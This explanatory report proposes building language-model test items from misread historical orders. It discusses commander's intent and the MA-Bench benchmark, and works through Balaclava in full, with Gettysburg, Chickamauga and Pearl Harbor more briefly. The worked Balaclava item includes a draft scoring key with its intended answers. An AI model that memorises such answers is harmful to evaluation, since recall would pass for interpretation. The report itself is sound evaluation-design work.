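# Using historical military orders to test how language models interpret intent

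## What a misread order could test in a language model

Commander's intent is the purpose and desired end state behind a military order. Officers state it so that subordinates can still act usefully when the literal instructions no longer fit the situation. Some orders are famous because their recipients acted on a meaning that the sender apparently did not intend. Such orders seem well suited to testing language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from large amounts of text and which people direct mostly through written instructions. A model that follows the wording of an instruction against its writer's purpose seems to make the same mistake as those recipients. It is less clear whether an old order can reveal this mistake, because the models' training data includes the history books that describe it.

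### Intent and the literal order

The US Army's *Mission Command* (2019), a manual on how commanders should direct their forces, defines an order as any spoken, written or signalled communication that conveys instructions from superiors to subordinates. The commander's intent is a short statement of the operation's purpose and end state, which lets subordinates work towards the commander's result "without further orders, even when the operation does not unfold as planned". Soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it easily, and it is probably too long if it exceeds a brief paragraph.

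In mission command, which relies on such statements, superiors state the purpose and subordinates choose the method. The US Army traces it to Prussian reforms after Napoleon's victory at Jena, and especially to Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857. The reformers had noticed that the officer on the spot often understands a battle better than the staff behind him, and that a detailed plan loses its value soon after the first serious fighting.

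Suppose a brigade commander sends a captain this note: "Hold the mill bridge until noon. Supply column crosses this morning." At noon the column is still an hour up the road. Read literally, the order has expired and the company may leave. But the commander presumably wrote "noon" because he expected the wagons to be across by then. He wanted the bridge held so the wagons could use it. A captain who leaves at noon obeys every word of the order but gives up the bridge before the wagons can cross.

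The hour in the order may have been chosen because the brigade's artillery will shell the bridge shortly after noon, and not because of the wagons. The US Army tells subordinates to consider two things before they act on their own initiative: whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting the coordination of the wider operation, and whether the action furthers the higher commander's intent. The right response to the same order can also depend on whether the captain has time to report and a working telephone. A subordinate who has time should try to report the new situation and recommend a course. One who cannot reach the commander, or who would lose a fleeting opportunity by waiting, must depart from the order, and in case of doubt should act, provided the action stays within the intent.

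In *Initiative and Intent*, a 1997 monograph from the Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, Ryan draws a useful distinction between *intent*, the broad aim of an operation, and *intentions*, the plan for achieving it, and complains that Army writers had used the two words interchangeably since 1905. Getting the wagons across is the intent, and leaving at noon is part of the intentions. The captain who leaves on time is following the plan after it has stopped serving the aim.

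Doctrine of this kind mostly concerns orders that events have made outdated. A misread order in the strict sense is a little different, because its words can already be read in two ways when it arrives. At Balaclava in 1854, according to EBSCO, Lord Cardigan took an imprecise order to mean the Russian guns and led his cavalry down a valley to attack them. In both situations, knowing the order's purpose helps the recipient decide when to stop following the words or which of two things they refer to.

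### Why the question has come up now

Armies have begun to use language models in staff work, the reading, planning and drafting that supports a commander. In July 2026 the US Army tried COA-GPT, an experimental planning tool that generates and compares possible courses of action, at a large exercise at Fort Irwin in California. Amar Marathe, who manages the programme, named clear communication of intent to machines as a major scientific hurdle, according to *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, an article posted on 29 July by DVIDS, the military's own media service. His team's remedy so far is a better interface, which lets leaders draw on a shared map, for instance. This helps leaders express their intent, but it leaves open how well the model can work out an intent that is badly expressed.

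Nichols (2026) argues in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that AI agents can receive intent. His evidence is a hobby network of agents in his basement that looks for underpriced computer hardware, so it should not carry much weight. He also cites 1.5 million users after six months for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Canter (2026), however, reports in *Automating the Action Officer* that Pentagon staff officers perform essentially the same duties as their predecessors did in 1956. Both can be right, because many people may use the tools before the work changes much.

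*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of what models can do. It is a benchmark, a standard set of test items for comparing models. The researchers wrote ten fictional crises and asked twenty models for a mission analysis, the brief in which a staff states the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Experts wrote 1,257 pass/fail requirements for these briefs, and the best model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62% of them. Across models, the pass rate was 58% when a single document stated the answer, 49% when the model had to combine several facts, and 33% when it had to infer a judgement that appeared in no document.

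One detail bears directly on misread orders. Models did comparatively well, at 66%, on the part of the brief that covers the higher command's mission and intent. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues put this down to the documents, which state the answer there, so that the model has only to carry it forward. With a misread order the statement of purpose is usually missing or garbled, and the recipient must do the kind of inferring at which the models scored worst. (How officers would have scored is unknown, because no human planners wrote briefs for comparison.)

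### The parts of a test item

In this report, a test item consists of an order, an information packet, a question and a scoring key.

The order is the sender's exact words, including any ambiguity. The information packet holds only what the recipient could know when the order arrived. For the mill bridge, it would include the captain's map, the sight of the column an hour away, the state of the telephone line and anything the brigade commander told him the night before. If the packet leaves out the telephone, the item has no settled answer, for the reason given above.

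The question needs careful wording. A model asked "What do you do now?" can pick the right action for a bad reason. Asking "What did the brigade commander want?" tests the interpretation directly, but it also hints that the order's wording may differ from the commander's intent. Asking "Where did the captain go wrong?" reveals that the captain misread the order.

The scoring key is the answer, set of acceptable answers or checklist used to mark the response. *MA-Bench* uses a checklist that weights each requirement from 2 to 9 by importance and deducts points when a brief makes a listed mistake, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. A language model marks the brief against the checklist without access to the packet, so that its own reading of the crisis does not affect the score. A key for the mill bridge could work similarly, with credit for connecting the hour to the wagons and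 a deduction for inventing a message from brigade.

### The attraction of historical orders

Test items can be invented indefinitely, but whoever invents one also plants the ambiguity and decides the answer, so a model may do well by guessing what a puzzle-setter would want. Historical orders weren't written as puzzles, and the people who misread them were often experienced professionals with every reason to get them right. The orders were also consequential, which is why people studied them. They are usually terse, so they fit easily into a test and leave their purpose largely unstated.

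Historical orders are documented, sometimes by both the sender and the recipient. The US Army manual reprints part of a letter of 4 April 1864 in which Ulysses S. Grant told William T. Sherman what he wanted done in the coming campaign and left him free to do it in his own way. Sherman replied on 10 April with a plan and a restatement of the aim in his own words, including a point about keeping the Confederate general Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant. These letters are very useful to a test designer because they record both the sender's purpose and the recipient's understanding of it, and were written before anyone knew how the campaign would end. But Sherman had understood his order. When a recipient misunderstood, the fullest explanations may date from after the disaster, when both men had reputations to protect.

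Old orders, such as those sent to cavalry in the nineteenth century, are also seldom secret. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues invented their crises partly because real planning packets are too sensitive to use.

Armies already teach from such cases. DVIDS's *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (2026) describes a software tool the Army's doctrine writers have for searching hundreds of texts for historical vignettes to illustrate a point. However, a vignette normally includes the outcome. In the manual's account of Sicily in 1943, high winds scatter American paratroopers far from their drop zones, small groups attack whatever enemy they find nearby, and the operation succeeds in large part because of them. This works as a lesson in initiative but would need a good deal of work to become a test, because the reader learns that the paratroopers chose well by learning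 that they won.

### Four conditions for a usable item

To be usable as a test item, a historical order must require the model to do more than recall how events ended, and the designer must be able to reconstruct what the recipient knew. The scoring key must also be defensible, and the score must not reward an answer just because it matches a lucky result.

The obvious worry is contamination, the presence of a test item, its answer or its outcome in a model's training data, which can make recall look like interpretation. A model trained on fifty accounts of a battle can explain what the general meant without interpreting the order. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues ruled out contamination by exact text by writing packets that existed nowhere on the public internet. They have since released the packets and checklists, so later models may well train on them. A famous order never had even that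 temporary protection. The orders with the best evidence for an answer key are also likely to be the ones that models know best, because well-documented orders tend to be famous.

Reconstructing the recipient's knowledge is difficult for a different reason. Hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event more predictable once its outcome is known, can distort the packet before any model sees it. A writer who knows that enemy cavalry was behind the hill will be inclined to mention the hill. *MA-Bench* withholds every document that a staff would produce only after finishing its mission analysis, and its software checks before each run that none has been included. A historian can apply the same rule, but has to use letters, maps and testimony, which may conflict, to work out what one man could see from where he stood.

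In the foreword to *Mission Command in the 21st Century* (Finney and Klug, 2016), Lieutenant General Robert Brown explains a diagram that shows the commander's intent as a shaded area. The commander's ideal solution is at the centre, a typical subordinate's solution is in a corner but still inside, and a third solution is outside and needs correcting. By this standard, an answer key that accepts only what the commander would have done is too strict. The captain at the bridge could hold it with his whole company, or leave half there and send the rest to hurry the wagons along, but he could not march off without a word.

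It is hard to tell where the edge of the area lies. Experts disagree about marks even when they have a written checklist. Four qualified planners graded the same 190 verdicts for *MA-Bench* and split two against two on 26 of them. Their agreement was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is unanimity. They only had to decide whether a brief met a stated requirement, which is presumably easier than deciding what a dead general wanted.

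Finally, outcome bias is judging a decision by its result instead of by what was known when it was made. It affects the grade a decision gets, whereas hindsight bias affects how likely the result seems to have been. Suppose the captain stays for the wagons, as he should, and at half past twelve unreported cavalry captures him and the column. Another captain leaves at noon because he thinks no further than the word "noon", and saves his company. An answer key copied from the historical result would favor the second captain. This error is easy to make with military disasters, because a reading of the note that led to slaughter looks stupid even if it was reasonable.

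### Existing tests nearby

Three searches in October 2026, two of the preprint server arXiv and one of the open web, found no benchmark built from misread orders. One may still exist, especially since armies need not publish theirs. The searches did find several related tests. *WARBENCH* (2026) draws 136 tactical scenarios from warfare since 1945. *SALUTE* (2026) has questions based on military doctrine and news. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) tests 21 commercial models with 519 prompts on the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. The US Army War College (2026) gave four commercial models its oral comprehensive examination, and no faculty examiner failed any of them.

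The older paper *Ethics, Rules of Engagement, and AI* (2022) is closer to the subject. It starts from the observation that training and legal enforcement do not ensure that subordinates follow the intent of a lawful order, and it proposes using language models to examine intent through synthetic narratives. Its aim is to study how people might interpret an order, whereas a test built on misread orders would examine how the model itself interprets one.

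## The order at Balaclava, worked as a test item

The charge of the Light Brigade is probably the most famous result of a misread order. It makes a good worked example because the order survives and both its sender and its recipient explained themselves at length within five months. Any model will have seen the story in training, so the identifying details in the item built here would need to be changed before use.

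In October 1854, during the Crimean War, British, French and Ottoman forces were besieging the Russian naval base at Sevastopol and supplying the siege through the harbour at Balaclava. According to the National Army Museum's *Battle of Balaklava*, the Russians attacked at dawn on 25 October, seized Turkish positions on the Causeway Heights, the ridge above the supply road, and took several British naval guns. Three days later the British commander, Raglan, described these positions as four small, hastily built redoubts, three of them with guns, and another fortification on a higher hill.

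Lord Lucan commanded Raglan's cavalry, which had a Light Brigade under Lord Cardigan and a Heavy Brigade under James Scarlett. At about half past nine the Heavy Brigade charged uphill into a much larger force of Russian cavalry and routed it. The museum's timeline puts the misread order at 10.45. At 11.10 the Light Brigade set off down a valley towards a Russian battery, with more Russian guns on either side.

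### The wording of two orders

Lucan received four written orders that morning. He read them aloud in the House of Lords on 19 March 1855, and they appear in Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates, under *Report of the Battle of Balaklava*. Only the third and fourth matter much here. Richard Airey, Raglan's quartermaster general, signed both.

The third order was for the cavalry to advance and "take advantage of any opportunity to recover the heights", with infantry in support. In the original, which Lucan offered for the peers to inspect, a full stop separates the statement that the infantry "have been ordered" from "Advance on two fronts", so the cavalry should advance on two fronts. Raglan quoted the order without the stop in a letter of 16 December 1854, also in Hansard, so that the infantry has orders to advance. Lucan accused nobody of tampering, since the mistake might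 have been in a copy he had supplied himself. A test item should use the original, because Raglan's version makes the promised support sound firmer than it did in the note Lucan held.

Thirty to forty minutes later Captain Louis Nolan galloped up with the fourth order. In it, Raglan asked for a quick cavalry advance "to the front". Lucan's men were to "follow the enemy" and to stop the Russians from "carrying away the guns", if they could. The order adds that horse artillery "may accompany" and that French cavalry "is on your left", and it is marked "Immediate". EBSCO's transcription keeps the abbreviations "Attily" and "yr", which suggest that Airey wrote in a hurry.

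Modern accounts often quote this order loosely. The version that operations researcher Michael Armstrong quoted in The Conversation omits "follow the enemy". Lucan's critics in Parliament stressed those three words, so a test designer who copied that version would lose one of the item's best clues.

### What Raglan saw and what Lucan saw

Raglan was on very high ground about a quarter of a mile behind Lucan. Through his telescope he could see the Russians bringing up horses and lasso tackle to remove the captured guns, according to History Revealed's *The Charge of the Light Brigade*, and he assumed they were about to withdraw. To him "the guns" were the British guns in the redoubts, "the enemy" was the force that seemed to be leaving with them, and "the front" was presumably the ridge where he saw this happening. He may have been wrong. Lucan told the Lords that the guns did not move that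 day, though he added that he could produce half a dozen people who had shared Raglan's impression.

The cavalry commanders lacked that view. According to the National Army Museum, they could see only a Russian battery at the end of a heavily defended valley. From their position, "the front" could easily mean straight ahead, where there were also guns and an enemy.

In a letter to Raglan of 30 November 1854, which he read to the Lords and which is in Hansard, Lucan wrote that he had asked Nolan where to attack and what to do, "as neither Enemy nor Guns were within Sight". But he also wrote that he had just warned Nolan of the dangers of the attack, which is odd if he could see no enemy. Cardigan told the Lords that the whole Light Brigade could see the Russian cavalry behind the battery for at least twenty minutes. By March Lucan said he had asked his questions in scorn, because he thought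 the order absurd. The accounts fit together best if the redoubt guns were out of sight and the valley battery was in plain view.

Lucan wrote that Nolan replied by pointing to the far end of the valley and saying, "There, my Lord, is your enemy; there are your guns." Nolan never gave his own version. According to Cardigan, a shell killed Nolan before the brigade had gone twenty yards.

### The information packet

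The packet should contain what Lucan could have known when he had to decide. The table grades each fact by the date of its earliest record in the sources used here and shows where the fact belongs in the test item.

| Fact | Earliest record | Place in the item |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the third and fourth orders | Written that day | Packet |
| Officers must obey an aide-de-camp's order as if the general had given it in person | Queen's Regulations, as Lucan quoted them in March 1855 | Packet |
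| Raglan thought the Russians were removing captured guns | Soon after: Raglan, 28 October 1854 | Scoring key |
| Nolan's words and gesture | Soon after: Lucan, 30 November 1854 | Packet, as a second stage |
| The battery and the cavalry behind it were visible from the valley | Soon after: Cardigan, March 1855 | Packet |
| The infantry had not formed up to attack | Soon after: Lucan, March 1855 | Packet, with his name attached |
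| Airey briefed Nolan orally before writing the order down | Soon after: Lucan, March 1855, reporting Airey | Left out |
| The captured guns never moved | Soon after: Lucan, March 1855 | Left out |
| Positions on a plan used in sworn statements | Years later: 1863 | Left out, except as a check |

"Soon after" covers a wide range. Raglan's despatch of 28 October came before any public quarrel. Lucan wrote his letter after the printed despatch had reached the Crimea and he had read that he was at fault. By March 1855 he had lost his command and was asking for a court martial. His account of Nolan's words is self-interested and was written five weeks after the charge, but there is no good way to leave it out, because nothing else in the packet explains why an experienced officer sent cavalry down that valley.

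The late material is easier to set aside. The National Archives' *Plan showing Charge of the Light Brigade* marks the changing positions of troops and artillery, and its notes connect it with affidavits that two men swore in May 1863. General Lord George Paget, who led the second line of the charge, added remarks on the controversy in *The Light Cavalry Brigade in the Crimea* (1881). Both may be accurate, but the men who produced them had had years to hear other people's versions, and a reader can't easily tell what they saw from what they had since been told.

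### Recover the guns on the heights

In the standard interpretation, the order was meant to send the cavalry to the Causeway Heights, where the Russians were taking away British guns that the cavalry could not see. Marjie Bloy gives this interpretation in her introduction to an extract from Hibbert's *The Destruction of Lord Raglan* (1961).

The best evidence for it is the phrase "carrying away". An army carries away guns it has captured, but has no reason to remove a battery that is in position and ready to fire. The third order, which mentions recovering the heights, also supports it. Henry Berkeley, a member of the House of Commons who wanted Lucan tried, made two more arguments from the wording, recorded in Hansard's *Case of the Earl of Lucan*. He argued that cavalry cannot "follow" an enemy that is standing still and facing it, and that Raglan would hardly have suggested taking a few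 light six-pounders along if he had meant them to face the whole of the Russian artillery.

Lucan answered that he had no reason to connect the two orders. The fourth order does not mention the heights or the infantry. He also maintained that there were no Russians on the ridge west of the third redoubt, so there were no heights to recover, only forts. He considered assaulting forts the infantry's job.

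### Attack the battery at the end of the valley

This reading rests mainly on Nolan's gesture and the words "to the front" and "Immediate". Lucan also inferred from the line about the French cavalry that the French were to join in, and that they would bear the brunt alone if he hung back.

But nobody was carrying the battery away, and the note does not contain the word "attack", as Raglan later pointed out. The plan also looked bad. Armstrong explains that cavalry normally took guns from the flank. Before setting off, Cardigan warned Lucan that there were artillery and riflemen on the hills on both sides, and Lucan agreed. When everyone who must carry out an order thinks it mad, they have quite possibly misunderstood it.

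However, Lucan may not have confused the two sets of guns at all. By his account in March he asked Nolan, "What guns are we to recover?", and one can only recover one's own guns. He also told the peers that Nolan had pointed in the direction in which the Russians would have taken the captured guns. If that is true, Lucan understood correctly what "the guns" were and still sent the brigade down the valley, because he believed they had gone that way. A test that asks only where the cavalry should ride cannot distinguish this from mistaking the Russian battery for the object of the order. (It is also possible that Lucan worked this out afterwards. His November letter contains nothing about recovering guns.)

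### Halt and ask

Lucan did ask for clarification, but from Nolan, who had delivered the order, not from Raglan. The Duke of Richmond, a former aide-de-camp to Wellington, told the Lords that he would have sent Nolan back to his general and relied on the written order. According to Lucan, Raglan told him on the evening of the battle that a lieutenant general should have used his discretion and not made the charge.

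It is uncertain whether Lucan had time to send for further instructions. The museum's timeline puts 25 minutes between the order and the charge, and Raglan was only a quarter of a mile away, although uphill. Lucan said he had no opportunity to send, and he had reason not to delay, because the order was marked "Immediate" and concerned guns that were being taken away. He also said that part of his force was already on the ridge, so he might have learned something by sending an officer along it to look.

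There was also a discouraging precedent for seeking clarification, which Lord Elcho, a relative of Lucan's, raised in the Commons. At the battle of Minden in 1759, Lord George Sackville received two orders that seemed to conflict and rode to his commander to clear them up. A court martial found him guilty of disobedience. After the battle of the Alma, a month before Balaclava, Lucan had asked Raglan for orders that left him more discretion, and he said he received no reply. A cautious man might well have concluded from this that his commander did not want questions.

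### How people divided the blame

Raglan blamed Lucan, and Lucan blamed Raglan and Nolan. Lord Hardinge, the army's commander in chief in London, sided with Raglan and thought Lucan should have followed the written note and ignored what Nolan said. Richmond agreed, but he also had doubts about Nolan, who had written a book full of what Richmond called "fantastic notions" about cavalry. The Earl of Derby was more sympathetic to Lucan. He thought Raglan had faulted Lucan for using his discretion over the third order and then for not using it over the fourth.

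General Sir George Cathcart, who commanded an infantry division, gave an early verdict in a private letter to his wife on 2 November 1854. He wrote that neither Lucan nor Cardigan was to blame, and he faulted those who had ordered "the impossible". He died at Inkerman three days later with the letter on him, so he was not writing for the public and had not read the printed despatch. But he was not quite neutral, because his division was part of the support the cavalry had waited for, and in the same letter he explains that it had six miles to march. Lucan himself also chose the extract of the letter that he read to the Lords.

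Cardigan's reputation fared best in these debates because he had objected to the order and then obeyed it. Airey received surprisingly little criticism, although he had briefed Nolan and signed both the third and fourth orders. The fourth order omitted the word "heights", which had appeared in the third and would have made the target clear.

Later writers disagree too. Hugh Small, in History Today's *Why the Light Brigade Charged*, summarizes Cecil Woodham-Smith's explanation as Lucan and Cardigan being too hostile to each other to discuss what Raglan meant. In a scene from her book *The Reason Why* (1953), extracted on The Victorian Web, much of the order has already been lost when Cardigan tells Paget that they are "to make an attack to the front", without mentioning any guns.

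Others put more of the blame on Nolan. International Business Times' *Errant junior officer to blame for disastrous Charge of the Light Brigade* describes a letter by Lieutenant Frederick Maxse, found in the British Library, as evidence that Nolan exaggerated Raglan's orders. Terry Brighton's *Hell Riders* (2004) uses regimental archives to tell the story in the survivors' own words, according to Black Gate's *The Charge of the Light Brigade at the Battle of Balaklava*. The survivors' accounts are good evidence of what the charge was like, but few troopers can have known what Raglan intended.

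Small's theory is that the generals gave way to their men, who were bored, sick and tired of taunts that they were afraid of the Cossacks. As evidence, he notes that men joined the ranks without permission and that the brigade rode faster than regulations allowed. He also argues that neither commander ever said in his defence that he had feared an official reprimand. That seems to be wrong about Lucan, at least, who asked the Lords whether a general who disobeyed an aide-de-camp's order "would not risk the loss of his commission". Even if Small is right, his theory explains why the cavalry obeyed an order it thought foolish, not what the order meant.

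### Raglan's account of his own intent

Apart from the orders themselves, everything Raglan is known to have said about his purpose dates from after the disaster. The London Gazette printed his despatch of 28 October on 12 November. In the text reproduced by Dickens Journals Online, he wrote that the cavalry had not been able to regain the heights immediately, that "an attempt was making to remove the captured guns", and that he had therefore wanted Lucan to follow the enemy "in their retreat". The order does not contain those last three words, so the despatch might make it seem that Raglan had told Lucan the enemy was retreating, when he had only assumed it.

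Raglan's letter of 16 December, written after Lucan had protested, goes much further. Raglan wrote that Lucan had neglected the third order and that the fourth was connected with a repetition of it. He added that nothing in the fourth order required an attack "at all hazards", and that Lucan should have brought up the horse artillery and invited the French to help.

These claims are not equally well supported. The claim that "the guns" meant the captured guns is well supported, because the words "carrying away" were written before anything had gone wrong, and because Lucan, who disputed nearly every line of the letter, accepted it. The connection between the two orders is less certain. Raglan had put them in one sentence before the quarrel began, but Lucan said that neither he nor Airey mentioned any connection when they first discussed the charge. The suggestion that Lucan was free not to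 attack is the weakest. It is hard to see how cavalry could stop an army from removing guns without attacking it, and Lucan made this point to the Lords with some anger. Hardinge's defence rested on Raglan's character. He said that a man of Raglan's honour would not have insisted on something untrue.

So a scoring key can rely on Raglan for which guns he meant, but should not rely on him for how much freedom he had left Lucan.

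### Would another charge have worked?

Connors, Armstrong and Bonnett (2015) used a mathematical model to estimate how other charges might have ended in *A Counterfactual Study of the Charge of the Light Brigade*. They adapted the model from research on naval combat with cruise missiles and aircraft carriers, and calibrated it to the historical troop strengths and losses so that it reproduced the actual charge. They then changed the target, the force, or both. The figures here are from Armstrong's account in The Conversation.

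| Charge | British losses | Survivors | Russians per survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light Brigade, valley (actual) | 469 of 664 | 195 | 11 |
| Light Brigade, heights | 19% higher | 106 | 41 |
| Both brigades, heights | 51% higher | 661 | 7 |
| Both brigades, valley | 22% higher | 794 | 3 |

In all four cases the cavalry overran the guns but then had difficulty with the troops behind them. Only the charge by both brigades along the valley, which Lucan had begun before he halted the Heavy Brigade, looked as if it might have won. Armstrong notes that the Heavy Brigade had beaten Russian cavalry that morning while outnumbered two to one. The National Army Museum gives 800 against 3,000, or nearly four to one, which would help his case.

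The figure of 469 losses is close to the 475 horses lost and apparently includes every man who was no longer mounted. That is reasonable in a study of fighting strength, but it doesn't mean that 469 men were killed or wounded. Brewminate reproduces a casualty return that lists only 110 killed, 130 wounded and 58 captured. The model's results for the alternatives are also harder to check than its result for the real charge, which the researchers set it to match. John Bonnett claims only that such work can "produce some evidence" about which factors mattered, according to Brock University.

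Armstrong (2017), in *Could the Charge of the Light Brigade have worked?* and the longer article it introduces, concludes that Lucan's misunderstanding of his orders was fortunate, because the charge Raglan intended would have been the worst of the four. That may well be true of the result, but it does not support Lucan's decision, because he had no such estimates and did not choose the valley to save lives. Nor does it count against the standard reading, since Raglan could have wanted the guns on the heights and been wrong to want them. Raglan also thought the Russians were pulling out, whereas the study assumes 4,400 of them were on the heights ready to fight, so it does not test the situation he believed he was in. A scoring key that gave credit for fewer casualties would reward a model for sending the brigade at the wrong guns.

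### A question for this item

The test works better if the designer puts the model in Lucan's place, with the written order but without Nolan's reply, and tells it, "You command the cavalry. Write the orders and messages you send now." The model can then advance, refuse or ask for clarification without any of these being suggested to it. Asking what Raglan wanted would give the same hint as it did with the mill bridge. After the model responds, the designer asks, "Which guns did you take the order to mean, and what in the papers made you think so?" The designer can then add Nolan's words and gesture and repeat both prompts.

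The packet must also include the rules Lucan served under. Modern American doctrine would direct him to report if he had time, but the Queen's Regulations required him to obey an aide-de-camp as he would the general.

The key for the second question can be fairly firm. The guns are the captured British ones, and a good answer will cite "carrying away" or the earlier order about the heights and recognise that the guns are out of sight. The key for the first question must be looser. It could accept a move towards the redoubts, or a message to Raglan while the brigades get ready, but it should reject a charge at the battery if the model has mistaken the battery for the guns the Russians are carrying away. The hard case is a model that identifies the captured guns correctly, takes account of what Nolan says, and sends the cavalry down the valley after them. Officers who knew the army and its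 rules disagreed in 1855 about whether Lucan should have obeyed, so the key should record that answer as disputed, not as an error of interpretation.

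## Four other orders and the different errors they contain

At Balaclava, "the guns" could mean two sets of guns, and the cavalry could see only the wrong set. Other famous orders went wrong in different ways. At Gettysburg, a general left a decision to his subordinate without saying how much it mattered to him, and at Chickamauga, a general was mistaken about his own line. Before Pearl Harbor, headquarters did not react to a reply that should have worried it. At Leyte Gulf, several people treated an admiral's plan as settled fact. A model might handle one of these problems well and another badly, so a single score for "misread orders" would be hard to interpret.

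### Gettysburg: a condition nobody defined

On the afternoon of 1 July 1863, Confederate troops drove part of the Union army back through Gettysburg to Cemetery Hill. Robert E. Lee, the Confederate commander, wanted Richard Ewell, one of his corps commanders, to take the hill. Ewell did not attack it that day. The Union army kept the high ground, and Lee lost the battle two days later.

Lee gave the order orally. Its usual wording comes from his second, more detailed report on the campaign, printed in *Gettysburg Campaign Part II*, a volume of the official records of the American Civil War. Lee wrote that he had told Ewell to carry the hill "if he found it practicable, but to avoid a general engagement" until the other divisions arrived. *Records Related to Franklin County Regiments*, a university collection that reprints the report, dates it to January 1864. HistoryNet points out that the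 words about practicability had never appeared in print before then, more than six months after the battle.

This is unclear in some popular accounts. William Welsh, on the Warfare History Network site, presents the order as a dispatch to Ewell that reads "Carry the hill occupied by the enemy, if he found it practicable". But Lee would hardly have written "if he found it" to Ewell himself. The third person shows that the sentence comes from Lee's report. A test designer who used it as the original order would be using words that Lee chose after he had lost the battle.

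Ewell already had one warning when the order came. Around noon he had sent an aide to tell Lee that he meant to join the fighting, and the answer, according to HistoryNet, was "Do not charge; I want to avoid a general engagement." Later he sent word that two of his generals were eager to attack the hill if other troops supported them on their right. According to Welsh, Lee told Ewell to take it if possible but said he had no men to spare. Ewell decided to wait for another of his divisions, but it arrived late, and by then Union troops had occupied the point he meant to seize.

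Some people read Lee's condition as a courtesy. On this view he wanted the hill, and "practicable" excused Ewell only from attempting the impossible. Welsh reports that several officers thought Stonewall Jackson, Ewell's famous predecessor, would never have let the chance slip. Others think that Lee really did leave the choice to Ewell. HistoryNet argues that Ewell had legitimate reasons to find an attack impracticable, and that even Jackson would not have stormed the hill without knowing what was behind it. (Ewell was not shy of assaults in general. In his *Official Report of Lieut. General Richard Ewell* he describes ordering one on 14 June, after going over the ground with the general who was to lead it.)

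The second view seems more convincing, because Lee refused the support Ewell had asked for and still wanted to avoid a general engagement. It is hard to take a hill from an army without risking one. If this is right, Ewell did not misread the order, and the fault was Lee's for not saying how much he would risk to take the hill.

The exchange about support would make a good second stage in a test. The designer could give the model the conditional order, see whether it works out what an attack would need and asks for it, and then supply Lee's refusal. However, there is no reliable text of the order. A scoring key that required an attack would also be wrong, because the order allowed declining to attack.

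### Chickamauga: an order to close a gap that did not exist

On 20 September 1863 William Rosecrans, who commanded a Union army in Georgia, heard that Brannan's division was leaving the middle of his line to help the far left. He assumed it had gone, which would have left a gap between Reynolds's division and Thomas Wood's. So at 10.45 a.m. he had an aide write to Wood, telling him to "close up on Reynolds as fast as possible, and support him".

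But Brannan had not moved. Wood could not close up on Reynolds with a division in between, so he pulled his troops out of the line and marched them round behind Brannan. This opened a real gap, and a Confederate attack soon came through it and broke the Union right. Over the whole battle the two armies lost nearly 35,000 men, according to Essential Civil War Curriculum's *The Battle of Chickamauga*.

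The wording of this order is much more certain than that of the Gettysburg order. Rosecrans and Wood both copied it into their reports, and the copies differ only in minor details. Both reports are in *Chickamauga Part I*, another volume of the official records. Wood wrote that he received the order at about eleven. His division had seen little fighting that morning, but he was "well satisfied" that the enemy was in considerable force in front of him. He could also hear heavy firing from the left. So he knew where Brannan was, and he had good reason to think that leaving would be dangerous.

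Rosecrans maintained that once Wood found no gap to close, his "plain duty" was to report this and ask what to do. By his own account, Rosecrans was no more than 600 yards away. In Wood's defence, the order was urgent, and the noise from the left made it plausible that Reynolds needed help. The order also contained two conflicting instructions. To "close up on" a division means to move next to it in the line, while to "support" it usually means to take a position behind it. Because Brannan was in the way, Wood could only support Reynolds.

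*The Army of the Cumberland*, an old history of Rosecrans's army, partly blames the aide, who had no military experience before the war and wrote an order that "embraced much more" than Rosecrans intended. It also repeats an orderly's story that Wood said he was glad to have the order in writing and put it away carefully in his notebook. If this is true, Wood suspected a mistake and wanted proof that he was following orders. But the story is second-hand and should stay out of the information packet. The order is still controversial, and Major Craig Manville wrote a thesis about it at the US Army Command and General Staff College.

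This order is especially useful to a test designer because the sender's mistake is a matter of fact. Rosecrans had every reason to blame Wood, but he admitted that he had been wrong about Brannan. The scoring key can therefore require the model to notice that the order assumes a gap that doesn't exist. This may be too easy, because the packet has to tell the model that Brannan is still in line, perhaps a few sentences from an order that makes little sense if he is. Wood had to notice the same thing in the middle of a battle. The designer could make the item harder by giving the positions only as a list of map references, but then it would partly test map reading.

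### Hawaii: a report that nobody corrected

Lieutenant General Walter Short commanded the Army forces in Hawaii, whose main job was to protect the fleet base at Pearl Harbor. On 27 November 1941, ten days before the Japanese attack, the War Department warned him that negotiations with Japan seemed to be over and that hostile action was possible at any moment. It directed him to carry out reconnaissance and take any other measures he thought necessary, to avoid alarming civilians, and to report what he had done. Short replied that he had alerted his command to prevent sabotage and was in liaison with the Navy. The War Department had intended a different response but did not tell him so.

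Short had some reason to think of sabotage. On the same day Miles (1941), for Army intelligence, told Hawaii and several other commands that sabotage and espionage were probable and that hostilities were also possible. The Navy sent the commander of the Pacific Fleet a separate message that opened with the words "war warning", but the likely targets it named were the Philippines, the Thai or Kra Peninsula and possibly Borneo, all thousands of miles from Hawaii. According to the U.S. Navy's *Alert Message from Chief of Naval Operations* (1941), the fleet was to pass this on to the Army, so Short should have known of it. Another radiogram, dated 28 November, was evidently about subversion, because Short replied that he was taking "full precautions against activities of a subversive nature".

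Someone who read all this could reasonably have concluded that war would begin in Asia and that the danger in Hawaii came from people already there. The best evidence against this reading is the instruction about reconnaissance. Like "carrying away" at Balaclava, it doesn't fit the mistaken reading, since no one sends patrol aircraft to look for saboteurs. The Navy's warning also included an instruction to guard against sabotage, but only in the continental districts, Guam and Samoa, not in Hawaii.

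Short put his interpretation in writing, as Sherman did when he answered Grant in 1864, so his superiors had ten days to notice the misunderstanding before anything went wrong. A second test item could put the model in the role of an officer in Washington, give it the warning and Short's reply, and ask whether to send anything further. The item would also need to include the other messages, because a busy officer might easily have taken Short's reply about sabotage as the answer to a different message about sabotage.

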